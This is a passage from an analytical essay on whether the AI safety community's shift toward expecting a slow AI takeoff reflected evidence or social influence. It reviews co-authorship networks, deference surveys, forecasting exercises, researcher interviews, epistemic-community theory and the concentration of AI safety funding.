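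By their measure, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one of the two fields. Only 16.9% of pairs of one safety author and one ethics author were connected by five or fewer co-authorship links, compared with 21.5% when the researchers randomly shuffled the field labels. The separation is real but not extreme. About half the authors in the network had some work that matched keywords from both fields.

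Roytburg and Miller also found that the best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the two fields. The figure was still 52.9% with shuffled labels, so most of the concentration comes from the general shape of the network and would exist however the authors were divided. It is therefore weak evidence that the connection between the fields is fragile and depends on a small elite.

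None of this shows why views on takeoff changed. The data begin in 2020, when the shift was already under way, and exclude preprints and forum posts, where people mostly argued about takeoff. "Safety" here also includes technical work on making AI systems robust, by researchers who may have had no opinion on takeoff. Roytburg and Miller recorded who wrote papers together, but not what they believed or whom they cited.

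The study is somewhat relevant to diversity, since ethics researchers might have noticed assumptions that safety researchers shared. But few ethics researchers have written about takeoff, so their absence from the debate is little evidence of which side was right.

### A citation study of the takeoff debate

A dedicated study of takeoff views could cover 2008 to 2026, which would include the original debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky, the shift to slow takeoff and the later partial recovery of intelligence-explosion views. Researchers could start with about a dozen central texts from both sides and follow links in both directions for up to three steps, much as adams and Light did with citations. They should also search for posts that nobody links to, because the sample would otherwise miss neglected contrary evidence.

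The sources would have to include forum posts and informal reports as well as papers. *Selective and Deceptive Citation in the Construction of Dueling Consensuses* (Beers, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) drew on millions of Twitter posts to hand-code a large set of citations from arguments about masks during the COVID-19 pandemic, and found that communicators had turned the scientific evidence into two opposing consensuses. Coding informal sources is therefore practical, and it can reveal disagreements that a study of journals alone would miss.

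For each link, coders would record whether the writer agrees with the linked text, disagrees with it or is neutral. They would also record whether the writer relies on its data, its argument or only its author's opinion, and which definition of takeoff the writer has in mind. To address Shwed and Bearman's worry about biased experts, two people with opposite views on takeoff could code each link with the names hidden, and the researchers could report how often the two coders disagreed. Language models could do much of the first pass, though people would still need to check a sample. *Assessing citation integrity in biomedical publications* describes models for detecting citations that misrepresent their sources.

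A random sample of 400 links from each period would give percentages accurate to within about five points. In practice the accuracy would be lower, because a few prolific writers produce many of the links. Researchers could limit the number of links they take from any one author. This would also keep those writers from dominating the result.

Modularity, with hostile links counted as hostile, would show whether the debate ever closed. Other measurements would be needed to find out why:

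| Measurement | Expected if evidence drove the shift | Expected if a bandwagon drove it |
|---|---|---|
| Where chains of links end | Data or detailed arguments | Statements about what other people think |
| Share of chains that pass through a few central texts | Falls as people add their own analyses | Stays high or rises |
| Objections to slow takeoff | Supporters answer them and sometimes concede points | Supporters ignore them or mention them only in passing |
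| When people change their views | After new data or arguments, even if their colleagues have not moved | After their colleagues change, even if nothing new has appeared |
| Later work | Tests that could count against slow takeoff | Work that takes slow takeoff for granted |

Knowing when individual researchers changed their views would be especially useful, because a map of who agrees with whom can't show whether colleagues influenced each other or chose each other because they already agreed. *Disparate foundations of scientists' policy positions on contentious biomedical research* (Edelmann, Moody and Light, 2017) examines a similar problem, namely what drives scientists' positions when the empirical answers are unavailable or contradictory.

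Changes in vocabulary could provide an easier check. *Measuring Paradigmaticness of Disciplines Using Text* (Evans, Gomez and McFarland, 2016) measures how far a discipline's language is concentrated in a stable core of terms and how quickly other terms come and go. The method works on text from websites as well as journals. If people were making discoveries about takeoff, new terms should keep appearing around a stable core, but if they were only repeating a conclusion, the vocabulary should stay the same.

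Evans and colleagues also warn that an earlier measure of scientific progress, based on how recent a field's citations were, turned out to reflect how fast the literature was growing. AI safety also grew quickly, and the Alignment Forum, a site for technical posts, opened in 2018, just as views on takeoff began to shift. Researchers should therefore run the same measurements on another long-running topic from the same forums, such as decision theory. If its links and vocabulary changed in the same way, the changes in the takeoff discussion were probably caused by the growth of the field or the new site.

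The same coding should also cover the years before 2018. If writers who expected a fast takeoff mostly linked to one another's opinions, and later writers linked to data and answered objections, the shift would look like evidence correcting a fashion. If both groups linked mainly to the opinions of a leading figure, one fashion probably replaced another.

The biggest gap in such a study would be private conversation, because a researcher persuaded by a colleague in person might never link to the argument. One could estimate how often this happened by asking a few dozen of the sampled writers what had changed their minds and comparing their answers with the links in their writing.

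## What surveys and interviews of the community show

Researchers have asked people in AI safety what they believe and whose judgement they trust, which can reveal influences that don't appear in links or citations. But they have asked much more often about AI timelines (forecasts of when AI will reach roughly human level) than about takeoff.

### Whom people said they deferred to

In October 2022, 91 users of LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, two sites that host much of the debate about AI risk, answered a survey about whom they deferred to most, second most and third most on AI timelines. Clarke (2023), in *Deference on AI timelines*, reports that two answers came up at least twice as often as any other: the respondent's own view and Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work. Cotra's 2020 report had put the median date for transformative AI about 30 years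 away. Next came Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and Holden Karnofsky, one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, all well ahead of everyone else. The results hardly changed when Clarke gave more points to first choices than to third choices.

Clarke then grouped the people whose views rested on similar assumptions or arguments. Cotra, Karnofsky, Christiano and Cotra's report formed one cluster, so a respondent who named all three people had consulted fewer than three independent sources. The post that advertised the survey, *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, had raised the suspicion that people were treating one another's timelines as independent when they all came from the same ten or so thinkers.

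The popularity of "myself" as an answer is weaker evidence against this than it seems, because it probably overstates how many people had worked out their own view. Respondents were volunteers, and Clarke thought that people with their own views might have been keener to take part because having one is "cool". A commenter added that people may not like admitting to themselves, even in an anonymous survey, that they have no view of their own. Respondents also had to decide what counted as their own view. The advertising post gives the example of someone who spends half an hour putting their own numbers into Cotra's model without knowing whether they accept its assumptions. People might disagree about whether the result is an independent impression or deference to Cotra.

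The survey also missed second-hand deference. If a respondent named a friend whose forecast date came from Cotra, the results don't link the respondent to Cotra. Clarke suspected that some of the people named less often themselves deferred to those named more often. Both problems make deference look rarer than it was.

For takeoff, the results are only suggestive. Christiano and Yudkowsky, the main opponents on that question, both ranked near the top, so the respondents were not all following one leader. But a respondent could easily have trusted Cotra on timelines and Yudkowsky on takeoff. Cotra's report forecast when AI would be capable of raising world economic growth to 20–30% a year, enough to double output within four years. Anyone who adopted her date therefore had a rough date for the start of Christiano's slow takeoff, but would have learned nothing from it about how soon a one-year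 doubling might follow.

### Forecasts that nobody else saw

In 2017 the philosopher Toby Ord ran an exercise in which eight staff members at the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's institute in Oxford, each drew a curve showing how likely artificial general intelligence (AGI), or roughly human-level AI, was to exist by each date. They did not see one another's curves, and Bostrom did not take part. The curves reached 50% in 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. Ord described the exercise in December 2025 in a comment on Yudkowsky's *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025), which accused Open Philanthropy and its Oxford allies of letting bad forecasts control funding.

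The median is 2034, and removing any one of the eight forecasts does not change it. The mean is almost seven years later because of the two late forecasts.

These forecasts are better evidence of independent thinking than the answers to the deference survey. During the exercise, Ord's colleagues could not start a cascade or adjust their answers to avoid standing out. If they had announced their dates in turn, the person who thought 2079 might well have given a date closer to 2040. The 55-year range suggests that they were not simply repeating a house view.

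But people can influence one another long before they draw a curve. William MacAskill, another Oxford philosopher, recalled in the same discussion a "timelines scare" in 2017. DeepMind's Go programs had alarmed people, some leading safety researchers were arguing that AGI might be only five years away, and many others expected it in 10 to 20 years. Five of the eight forecasts fell between 2032 and 2035, within that 10-to-20-year range. The forecasters may have absorbed a number that was going around, or they may have read the same evidence and reached similar conclusions. Either way, their errors could be correlated, and with a correlation of 0.3, eight forecasts carry only about as much information as 2.6 independent ones.

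The exercise was also small, involved only one institute, and did not concern takeoff. A second set of curves, for the expected length of takeoff, would have provided a baseline from just before opinion began to shift.

### What machine-learning researchers expected

The longest series of answers about takeoff comes from machine-learning researchers, few of whom work on AI safety. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report surveys of 738 researchers in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023, all of whom had recently published at leading AI venues. The surveys repeated questions that AI Impacts had asked in 2016. Respondents were to imagine that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and then to say what would happen next. The median answers were:

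| Question | 2016 | 2022 and 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Is it broadly correct that AI doing nearly all research could make technological progress over ten times faster within five years? | About even | About even |
| Chance that technological progress speeds up dramatically within 2 years | 20% | 20% |
| The same within 30 years | 80% | 80% |
| Chance of AI vastly better than humans at all professions within 2 years | 10% | 10% |
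| The same within 30 years | 50% | 60% |

Machine-learning researchers did not move towards slow takeoff while people in AI safety were doing so. They also didn't have as far to move, since in 2016 the typical survey respondent already thought it unlikely that AI would become vastly superhuman within two years of matching people. People in AI safety were therefore moving closer to a view that machine-learning researchers already held. They may have been persuaded by the same considerations, deferred to the machine-learning researchers, or been joined by newcomers trained in machine learning.

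The steady answers are slight evidence against the idea that new results in AI caused the shift. Machine-learning researchers knew about GPT-3 as early as anyone, and their median views on takeoff did not change. But most of them had not thought hard about the subject. Only 7.6% of those asked in 2023 had given "a great deal" of thought to when such machines might arrive. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, separately surveyed 111 AI experts and found that a third had at most heard of the alignment problem. A good argument about takeoff could therefore have persuaded many people in AI safety without reaching most machine-learning researchers.

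The numbers need some caution because "about even" covered anything from 41% to 60%, so opinion could have moved quite a lot without changing the median answer. Wording also mattered a great deal elsewhere in the survey. In 2023, respondents gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but gave all occupations an even chance of becoming automatable only by 2116, although the two events sound almost identical. The wording of the takeoff questions stayed the same, so comparisons between years are safer than the levels in any one year.

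The same surveys show why views on timelines can't be used as a proxy for views on takeoff. Between 2022 and 2023, the year by which researchers gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047, but none of the takeoff medians changed.

### A survey from the middle of the shift

For *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, Clarke, ac and Schuett (2021) questioned the right people at nearly the right time. In August 2020 they contacted 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, at organisations including MIRI, Open Philanthropy and AI Impacts, and 75 replied. They asked respondents to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to estimate how likely each of five scenarios was to have been the cause. One scenario involved a single hostile AI that quickly became extremely capable.

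Such answers reveal little about how likely people thought a fast takeoff was. Suppose a researcher gives fast takeoff a 30% chance, and thinks that catastrophe would follow half the time after a fast takeoff but only 10% of the time after a slow one. Given that a catastrophe has happened, the probability that takeoff was fast is

(0.3 × 0.5) / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.68

This researcher expects a slow takeoff but would put most of the probability on the fast scenario.

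### Interviews with safety researchers

*Big Picture AI Safety* interviewed 17 experts between March 2023 and February 2024 and asked them to answer from their own understanding without deferring to others. Their answers are therefore close to independent impressions. Four thought a "hard takeoff" (extremely fast AI progress once AI can do most AI research) was likely, and one thought it was unlikely. Not every interview covered the subject, so the other 12 did not necessarily disagree with the four.

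Four out of five is surprising for a field that had supposedly come to expect a slow takeoff, especially since nobody from MIRI was available for an interview. Five people are too few to estimate the field's opinion, and people with strong views on takeoff may have been more likely to bring it up. But the result shows that some people outside MIRI believed in a rapid takeoff soon after the shift.

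The interviewees also meant different things by a rapid transition. David Krueger, an academic who works on AI safety, thought it highly plausible that the world could go from near normality to superhuman AI running amok in less than a month. Cotra expected a transition of several months to a couple of years. Trusting her on takeoff as well would not have led forum users who trusted her on timelines to expect a long takeoff, at least not by 2023.

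Some interviewees mentioned insularity and a lack of independent thought when asked about the AI safety community's mistakes. This is a useful admission from insiders, but it doesn't identify which of the community's opinions they thought people had copied.

### Researchers at AI companies and universities

Krueger later co-wrote *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), which is based on a larger set of interviews, with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had previously done so, and nine were academics. Twenty of the 25 considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, though technical doubts about explosive growth came up in 16 of the interviews.

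Researchers at the AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research by small steps. Academics more often saw major obstacles, such as AI's difficulty coming up with original research ideas, and were more sceptical about explosive growth. Participants in both groups said their close colleagues tended to share their views.

Some of the reasons participants gave were social. Company researchers said their leaders encouraged discussion of recursive improvement, while one participant said an academic who raised the subject risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Another thought academics could lose their funding for it. People who already believed in rapid progress were also more likely to leave universities for the companies. Sceptics added that companies have a financial motive to exaggerate because they depend on investors.

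Company researchers had also seen more of the evidence. One of them described watching progress from the inside for years and seeing one sceptical prediction after another fail. We would therefore expect a divide between companies and universities whether private evidence or local opinion was shaping people's views. Researchers who change jobs could help separate these explanations. Someone persuaded by what they saw at a company should still be persuaded after leaving, whereas someone who had absorbed the local opinion might gradually lose it. The four former company researchers had mixed views about how clear the path was, but four people are too few to settle the matter, and nobody had recorded their views while they still worked at the companies.

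The study has other weaknesses. Only 25 of the 182 people invited agreed to take part, and ten of the 25 came through personal contacts or other participants' recommendations. Field alone developed the categories for the answers, and a language model sorted participants into the positions shown in the charts.

The divide is only partial. A year later, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) argued that such an explosion was possible and that governments should urgently prepare for it. Its co-authors include the academics Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio as well as staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. But co-authors choose one another partly because they agree, so their agreement is weaker evidence of the community's views than the same number of interviews would be.

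### The 2026 summit poll

In February 2026, the organisers of a small summit on existential risk polled attendees, 59 of whom agreed to have their answers published. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2033, and half of the answers fell between 2031 and 2036. The median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%. The poll did not ask about takeoff.

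When the organisers presented these answers as the views of leaders and key thinkers in the field, readers objected. One argued that the organisers had chosen guests partly because they shared a set of ideas, recommended memos by some of the most central believers in those ideas, and then treated the guests' answers as a consensus. An organiser replied that an event about existential risk naturally attracts people who worry about it. The organiser added that the guests' own votes soon decided which memos were prominent, and that many guests had probably answered before reading them.

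The objection about invitations is the stronger of the two, since people who doubt that AI is dangerous or imminent would rarely attend such a summit. Their absence could narrow the range of answers even if no one influenced anyone else. Another reader suggested checking whether the organisers had invited the fiercest critics from each school of thought, including MIRI and academic machine learning. That would be a better test of variety than the number of guests. The organisers could check whether the memos mattered by comparing people's answers from before and after the memos came out.

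### A survey that could separate evidence from imitation

Nobody appears to have asked the same people in AI safety about takeoff both before 2018 and afterwards. AI Impacts asked about takeoff at suitable times, but it surveyed machine-learning researchers and drew a new sample each time. Ord had a suitable group in 2017 but asked about timelines. The interviews with safety researchers came after the shift.

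Surveying the same people twice matters because averages from two separate samples can hide most of the changes in opinion. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports how 264 experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records) rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, first in the summer of 2025 and again the following spring. The experts' average rose by only 0.20 of a level and the superforecasters' by 0.39, yet 15% of the participants moved up by more than one level and 11% moved down by more than one.

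A similar panel for takeoff should include everyone who was working on AI safety at the end of 2017 and a random sample of those who joined in each later year. It should also track down people who have left the field.

Participants would first give their independent impressions in private, before hearing anyone else's. They would estimate the probability that takeoff will be slow by Christiano's test and the number of years between the two levels of automation in Davidson's model.

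People can follow a consensus that doesn't exist. A survey can check for this by asking participants for their own answer and then for their guess at their colleagues' average answer. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* reports that alignment researchers generally did not expect AGI within five years but wrongly believed that their community did.

Participants would then give an adjusted view that takes other people's opinions into account, and name the people whose opinions mattered most. The weight they give to others is

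w = (adjusted view − independent impression) / (colleagues' supposed view − independent impression)

If someone estimates a 40% chance of slow takeoff from their own reasoning, thinks colleagues put it at 70%, and settles on 60%, their w is 20/30, or two thirds. If the panel's adjusted views averaged 65% and its independent impressions averaged 45%, deference would account for 20 points of the apparent agreement. The true figure would probably be higher, because nobody can fully separate their own impression from years of conversation.

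Participants should write down their reasons before seeing a list of possible ones, because the list might remind them of arguments that had never influenced them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* found that forecasters who broadly agreed about AI's effects often had very different reasons.

The survey should also ask people to estimate the returns to research effort, r, because the dispute partly depends on it. As Chan and colleagues discuss, r compares how quickly AI progress would expand an automated research workforce with how quickly further progress becomes harder. Once AI does all AI research, progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. Estimates for three areas of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9, with a lot of uncertainty. If evidence is shaping people's views, those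 who think r is high should tend to expect a faster takeoff. If their views on takeoff have little to do with their estimates of r or any other measurable quantity, imitation becomes a more likely explanation.

Respondents who had changed their mind would give the year and the cause, and supply an old email or post if they had one. Relying on memory alone is risky. MacAskill made a small error when he recalled Ord's 2017 forecast as 15 years, since the curve showed 17. People who have switched sides may misremember more, because they would like to have been early or to have had good reasons. Researchers could then compare the dates with those of each person's closest colleagues to see who changed their mind first.

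A panel that started now would rely on memories and old documents for the shift of 2018 to 2022, but it could follow the revival of intelligence-explosion views as it happens. Participants could say in advance how much particular findings would change their minds. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, has tried something similar with the Forecasting Research Institute (METR, 2025). They asked eight experts and ten superforecasters to predict how much AI progress would accelerate under several hypothetical conditions. If one of the findings appeared, people who respond to evidence should change their views by roughly the amount they had said, even if their colleagues did not. If views changed in a year when none of the findings appeared, the researchers could check whether people had moved towards what they believed their colleagues thought.

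## Institutions and money as causes of agreement

A survey panel could show whom people in AI safety follow, but not how those people became influential or why the field attracts so few sceptics. Employers, training programmes and funders affect both. Political scientists have studied how institutions give groups of experts political influence, and their best-known theory comes from Peter Haas.

### Haas's epistemic communities

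Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening article of a journal issue on experts in international politics, used the term "epistemic communities" for networks of professionals with recognised expertise in a subject that policymakers need to understand. Members share principled beliefs, which give them a reason to act, and causal beliefs about what produces a problem and what would fix it. They also share standards for judging claims and a set of policy aims. Economists as a profession may lack shared values even when they agree about causes, and members of an interest group may have values or interests in common but no agreed view of causes.

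Such communities gain influence when governments are uncertain. After a crisis, or when an issue is new and technical, leaders may not know which policy would serve their interests. Experts can then explain cause and effect, rule out some options and help to draft policy. Their influence lasts longer if members take posts in ministries and international bodies.

Haas expected members to respond to evidence. Unlike an interest group, they would withdraw from the policy debate if anomalies undermined their causal beliefs. During the ozone layer dispute, atmospheric scientists employed by a company kept to their scientific beliefs even when these conflicted with its immediate economic needs. But Haas also wrote that members' institutional ties and informal networks strengthen their commitment and discourage them from recanting. An outsider therefore has to check which tendency is stronger in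 each case.

A more basic objection is that the theory presumes the consensus it should explain. Shared causal beliefs are part of the definition, so anyone who identifies an epistemic community has already found agreement. Dunlop (2011), in *Epistemic Communities*, warns that a study that starts there may miss earlier politics, such as experts refining their position to gain access to decision-makers. Decision-makers also sometimes pick experts to justify a decision they have already made. For instance, European leaders who wanted a monetary union appointed the Delors Committee to supply the expertise for it. The committee's agreement was therefore weak evidence that a monetary union was a good idea.

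The objection matters a great deal to someone who wants to treat a consensus as evidence. It matters less for Haas's own purpose, since he was studying influence and accepted that a community's consensus might not be true. Haas (2019) later agreed that science's authority rests partly on an understanding of how experts reach consensus. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, suggests that socially cohesive groups persuade outsiders more easily, and that strong social ties can help members overcome substantive disagreements. If she is right, experts may agree partly because they get on well.

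The influence of institutions is easier to see when two groups have the same evidence. Dunlop found that expert communities in the United States and the European Union interpreted the same studies of growth hormones for livestock differently, and that governments used these interpretations to justify different policies. The studies alone can't explain why the experts disagreed. MIRI and Open Philanthropy likewise had access to much the same evidence about takeoff, so their differences must have come largely from their assumptions, methods or the people around them.

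AI safety fits only part of Haas's definition. Its members wanted to prevent a catastrophe and shared some policy aims, but they did not share a causal belief about takeoff. A researcher could expect either a fast or a slow takeoff and still belong to the field. Any pressure to agree about takeoff should therefore have been weaker than the pressure to agree that advanced AI is dangerous.

### How newcomers learn the field's views

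In 2024 the technology researcher Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues applied the term "epistemic community" to AI safety, using it more loosely than Haas to mean a community with clearly defined values and methods of producing knowledge. They argued that several overlapping groups interested in effective altruism (trying to do as much good as possible), longtermism (concern for the very long-term future) and existential risk had merged into one such community.

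According to CITP, the Princeton technology-policy centre where Ahmed presented the research, the team examined four places where the community produces and spreads its ideas: career advice and web forums, AI forecasting, AI safety research, and prize competitions. Any of them could spread a view about takeoff. Career advisers influence what newcomers read, forecasters publish numbers that others reuse, papers help their authors get jobs, and prizes draw attention to the questions the organisers consider important.

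This kind of study can show that such channels exist and how they reinforce one another, but not how much a channel changed anyone's beliefs, because Ahmed and her colleagues concentrated on AI safety and did not examine parallel communities in depth. The existence of a channel also doesn't count against the views that pass through it, since a reading list can spread a good argument as easily as a bad one.

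To illustrate how people enter the field, the team imagined a computer science student who joins a campus group, reads books such as Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and later takes a job at a technology company. A real student on this path would have met the case for a sudden takeoff first, so reading lists, like imitation of the founders, are unlikely to have started the shift towards slow takeoff. They may have helped to spread it once they included Christiano's post. Dated copies of the lists would help show whether organisers added arguments for slow takeoff before or after most members had accepted it. If they added them before, the lists may have influenced opinion, but if after, the lists probably reflected it.

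Much of this happened outside universities. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem, which freed them from academia's baggage but perhaps deprived them of some of its strengths. One of those strengths is tenure, which lets professors keep their jobs whatever a foundation's staff think of their forecasts. A researcher at a small charity may need the same foundation to renew a grant every year or two.

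### How concentrated the money is

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), updated on 1 November 2026, lists 13 funders. The largest by far is Coefficient Giving, the new name of Open Philanthropy, which gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. The amounts below are in millions of dollars:

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
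| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 |
| Four smaller funders | 7.2 | 33 |
| Total | 566.2 | 1,852 |

Coefficient's share is roughly 72% for 2025 ($409 million of $566.2 million) and 54% for 2026 ($1,000 million of $1,852 million). The billion dollars expected for 2026 covers all catastrophic risks, including pandemics, and if only 80% of it went to AI, Coefficient's share would be 48%. The 2025 figure includes $85 million from a general fund for catastrophic risks, without which the share would be 67%. Coefficient's share could also be higher than estimated, because its public database omits some of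 its AI grants.

Some money also appears in more than one row. Coefficient gave BlueDot Impact, one of the four smaller funders, a three-year, $25.6 million grant. Moskovitz is personally providing $29 million for the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round and about $5 million for the first round of Lightcone Commons. Adding those sums to Coefficient's raises the 2026 share from 54% to 56%.

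Another way to measure concentration is to ask how many funders of equal size would produce it. If each funder's share of the total is s, the answer is

effective number of funders = 1 / (sum of all the s²)

This gives 1.8 for 2025 and 3.0 for 2026. The field had about a dozen listed funders in 2025, but its money was as concentrated as if it had fewer than two.

The table leaves out most spending by companies and governments. A safety researcher at OpenAI or Anthropic does not need a grant from Coefficient, but they do need to satisfy their employer. The table also omits the computing power, worth $250 million over five years, that Nvidia has promised for safety and security research.

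The field had much less money when opinion on takeoff shifted than it did by 2022. The Centre for Effective Altruism estimated that spending on AI safety was about $9 million in 2017, and the careers organisation 80,000 Hours estimated that effective altruists spent about $40 million in 2019. Grant records for 2022 suggest that Open Philanthropy gave about $73 million and the FTX Future Fund, which belonged to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, gave about $32 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave about $7 million and the Long-Term Future Fund about $5 million.

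Open Philanthropy provided 62% of this $117 million. Adding a rough estimate of $32 million a year for safety teams at four AI companies would reduce that share to 49%. Shares for individual years between 2018 and 2021 would be less informative, because Open Philanthropy sometimes recorded several years' support at once. In 2021, for example, it gave a centre at Berkeley $11 million to spend over five years.

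A funder that provides a large share of a field's money can influence opinion there, but it does not necessarily do so. Open Philanthropy funded both sides of the takeoff debate. Its grantees included MIRI, AI Impacts and the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded. MIRI, where the best-known dissenters from slow takeoff worked, also had other donors, so its researchers could dissent without relying solely on Open Philanthropy's money. In 2021, the year it published its exchange with Christiano, MIRI received $15.6 million from an anonymous cryptocurrency donor and $4 million from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum.

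### Three routes from money to agreement

Grantees may come to agree with their funder because they want to please the people who pay them, or because the funder's staff convince them. In either case, successful and rejected applicants should hold similar views before the funder decides, and the successful ones should then move towards the funder's view. If they were only trying to please, they should move back once someone else pays them.

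Funders may also select people who already agree with them. Suppose 100 researchers apply for grants, and half expect a slow takeoff while the other half expect a fast one. A funder that expects a slow takeoff and accepts 60% of the first group and 30% of the second will support 30 people who expect a slow takeoff and 15 who expect a fast one. Two thirds of its grantees then agree with it, though nobody has changed their mind. Under selection, grantees and rejected applicants already differ in their views when they apply, and the difference does not grow afterwards.

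Donors in AI safety sometimes choose what to fund on grounds other than the quality of the work. Luke Muehlhauser, who works on AI governance at Open Philanthropy, has written that Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation, Good Ventures, did not consider itself the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. He added that Open Philanthropy recommended such work to other donors, and that a lack of promising proposals limited this work more than a lack of money. Good Ventures was selecting on politics rather than forecasts, but such choices can still affect which organisations survive, and so whose opinions an outsider hears.

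Funders and grantees may instead agree because they have responded to the same evidence. If so, people who never wanted the funder's money should change their views at about the same time and by about the same amount. Machine-learning researchers at universities could serve as a comparison if they had followed the arguments about takeoff.

Comparing how the views of grantees and rejected applicants change over time can separate the effect of grants from that of shared evidence. Suppose the average probability of slow takeoff rises from 40% to 60% among grantees and from 40% to 55% among rejected applicants. The rejected applicants' 15-point rise is an estimate of how much grantees' views would have changed without the grants, so the estimated effect of the grants is five points. That estimate could be too low if rejected applicants also adjust their views in the hope of succeeding next time.

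The fairest comparison is between people who narrowly won a grant and people who narrowly missed one, because the funder thought their proposals were about equally good. The Long-Term Future Fund would have plenty of both, as it accepted 19% of proposals in one round in 2021 and 54% in another. But no full list of applicants exists for most of the field's money. Coefficient, the OpenAI Foundation, Longview, Macroscopic and Astralis account for $1.65 billion (89%) of the $1.852 billion expected in 2026, and they mostly find grantees themselves or have no open application process. When funders choose whom to approach, they can select more easily, and outsiders are less able to detect it.

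Coefficient and Good Ventures now donate their shares in for-profit AI companies to a malaria charity by default, so that they can't profit from the policies their grantees promote. This removes one financial motive for favouring certain conclusions, but a funder with no shares may still prefer researchers who find its forecasts sensible.

Training programmes can both persuade people and select them. BlueDot started in 2022 as a training organisation and began making grants on a large scale in 2026. By 1 November it had made 1,276 grants totalling $9.15 million, an average of about $7,200. Someone might pick up a view on one of its courses and then receive a grant partly because they hold it. BlueDot could separate the two effects by asking participants about takeoff before the course, after it and when they apply for money. Its grants came too late to affect the original shift, but they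 could affect what the next generation of researchers believes.

### Yudkowsky's charge against Open Philanthropy

Testimony can sometimes fill gaps in the grant records. In December 2025, Yudkowsky asked people to refute a claim he had been making in private, that Open Philanthropy and effective altruists in Oxford had reached mistaken views about AI timelines and risk through poor reasoning. He said these views had determined funding and that their supporters had promoted them at the expense of better ones.

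His main examples were two reports by Open Philanthropy staff. Cotra's was about timelines, and Joe Carlsmith's estimated the risk of catastrophe from power-seeking AI at roughly 5%. Yudkowsky recalled staff telling him in person that these reports represented Open Philanthropy's view, and that this kind of view would determine MIRI's chances of getting funding.

He also said he would change his mind if, before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, people who expected AI sooner or thought it more dangerous had controlled substantial grants, or Open Philanthropy had put its reputation behind their views. Evidence that the organisation had let dissenters speak would not be enough. This distinction is useful because an employer can welcome disagreement in meetings and still ignore it when spending money.

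William MacAskill replied that people around Open Philanthropy had generally expected AI sooner than Cotra's report forecast. He cited Toby Ord as a typical member of the Oxford group who had expected AGI relatively soon and had put the existential risk from AI at 10%. Ord added that in his 2017 exercise, most of his Oxford colleagues had given dates well before Cotra's. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who also defended the reports, thought Yudkowsky had overstated the differences between their views but had the direction right. He saw the reports as earnest attempts to find the truth and to let others examine the reasoning. He said it was "kinda" confounding that a big funder employed the reports' writers, but he thought this mattered less than having the debate in public.

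Yudkowsky accepted that Open Philanthropy's staff had been earnest. But he argued that it is hard to stop what appeals to funders and friends from shaping one's beliefs, and that the staff had not treated this as a serious problem.

The replies are strong evidence against the idea that everyone in Oxford or around Open Philanthropy held one view, but much weaker evidence against the charge about money, because none of the three men named a grant that a dissenter had controlled. Yudkowsky's memory of his conversations is more relevant to that charge, but it is one person's account of events several years earlier. He was also an outsider, by his own description, and his institute had wanted the money. Open Philanthropy funded MIRI, so holding Yudkowsky's views did not rule out a grant, though it may have made one smaller. Internal memos from before ChatGPT would be much better evidence, especially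 if they recorded why staff had rejected proposals.

In a separate discussion, Muehlhauser addressed the suspicion that people soften their views on AI risk to be acceptable in polite company. He wrote that since 2010 his own reasoning had led him to think that building superintelligence under anything like current conditions would probably kill or disempower everyone. His overall view was more agnostic, partly because he gave weight to the opinions of others who had thought about it. He attributed his disagreement with Yudkowsky more to differences in epistemic practice, particularly over how confident anyone can be about poorly understood technology, than to social effects on what they say.

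This is a clear example of someone separating his independent impression from his deference to others. It also means a funder's staff can sound more moderate than their own reasoning would make them, even when they are neither afraid nor dishonest. But people are poor judges of social influences on themselves, so his explanation of his motives deserves less weight than his description of his views. A better test would be to compare his colleagues' public statements with their answers to an anonymous survey.

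The dispute concerns timelines and the risk of catastrophe, not takeoff. If everything Yudkowsky alleged were true, it would show that Open Philanthropy had favoured certain forecasts when making grants. That would make it somewhat more likely that the funder had done the same with takeoff, but it would not show that it had promoted slow takeoff.

### Funding shocks and prizes as natural experiments

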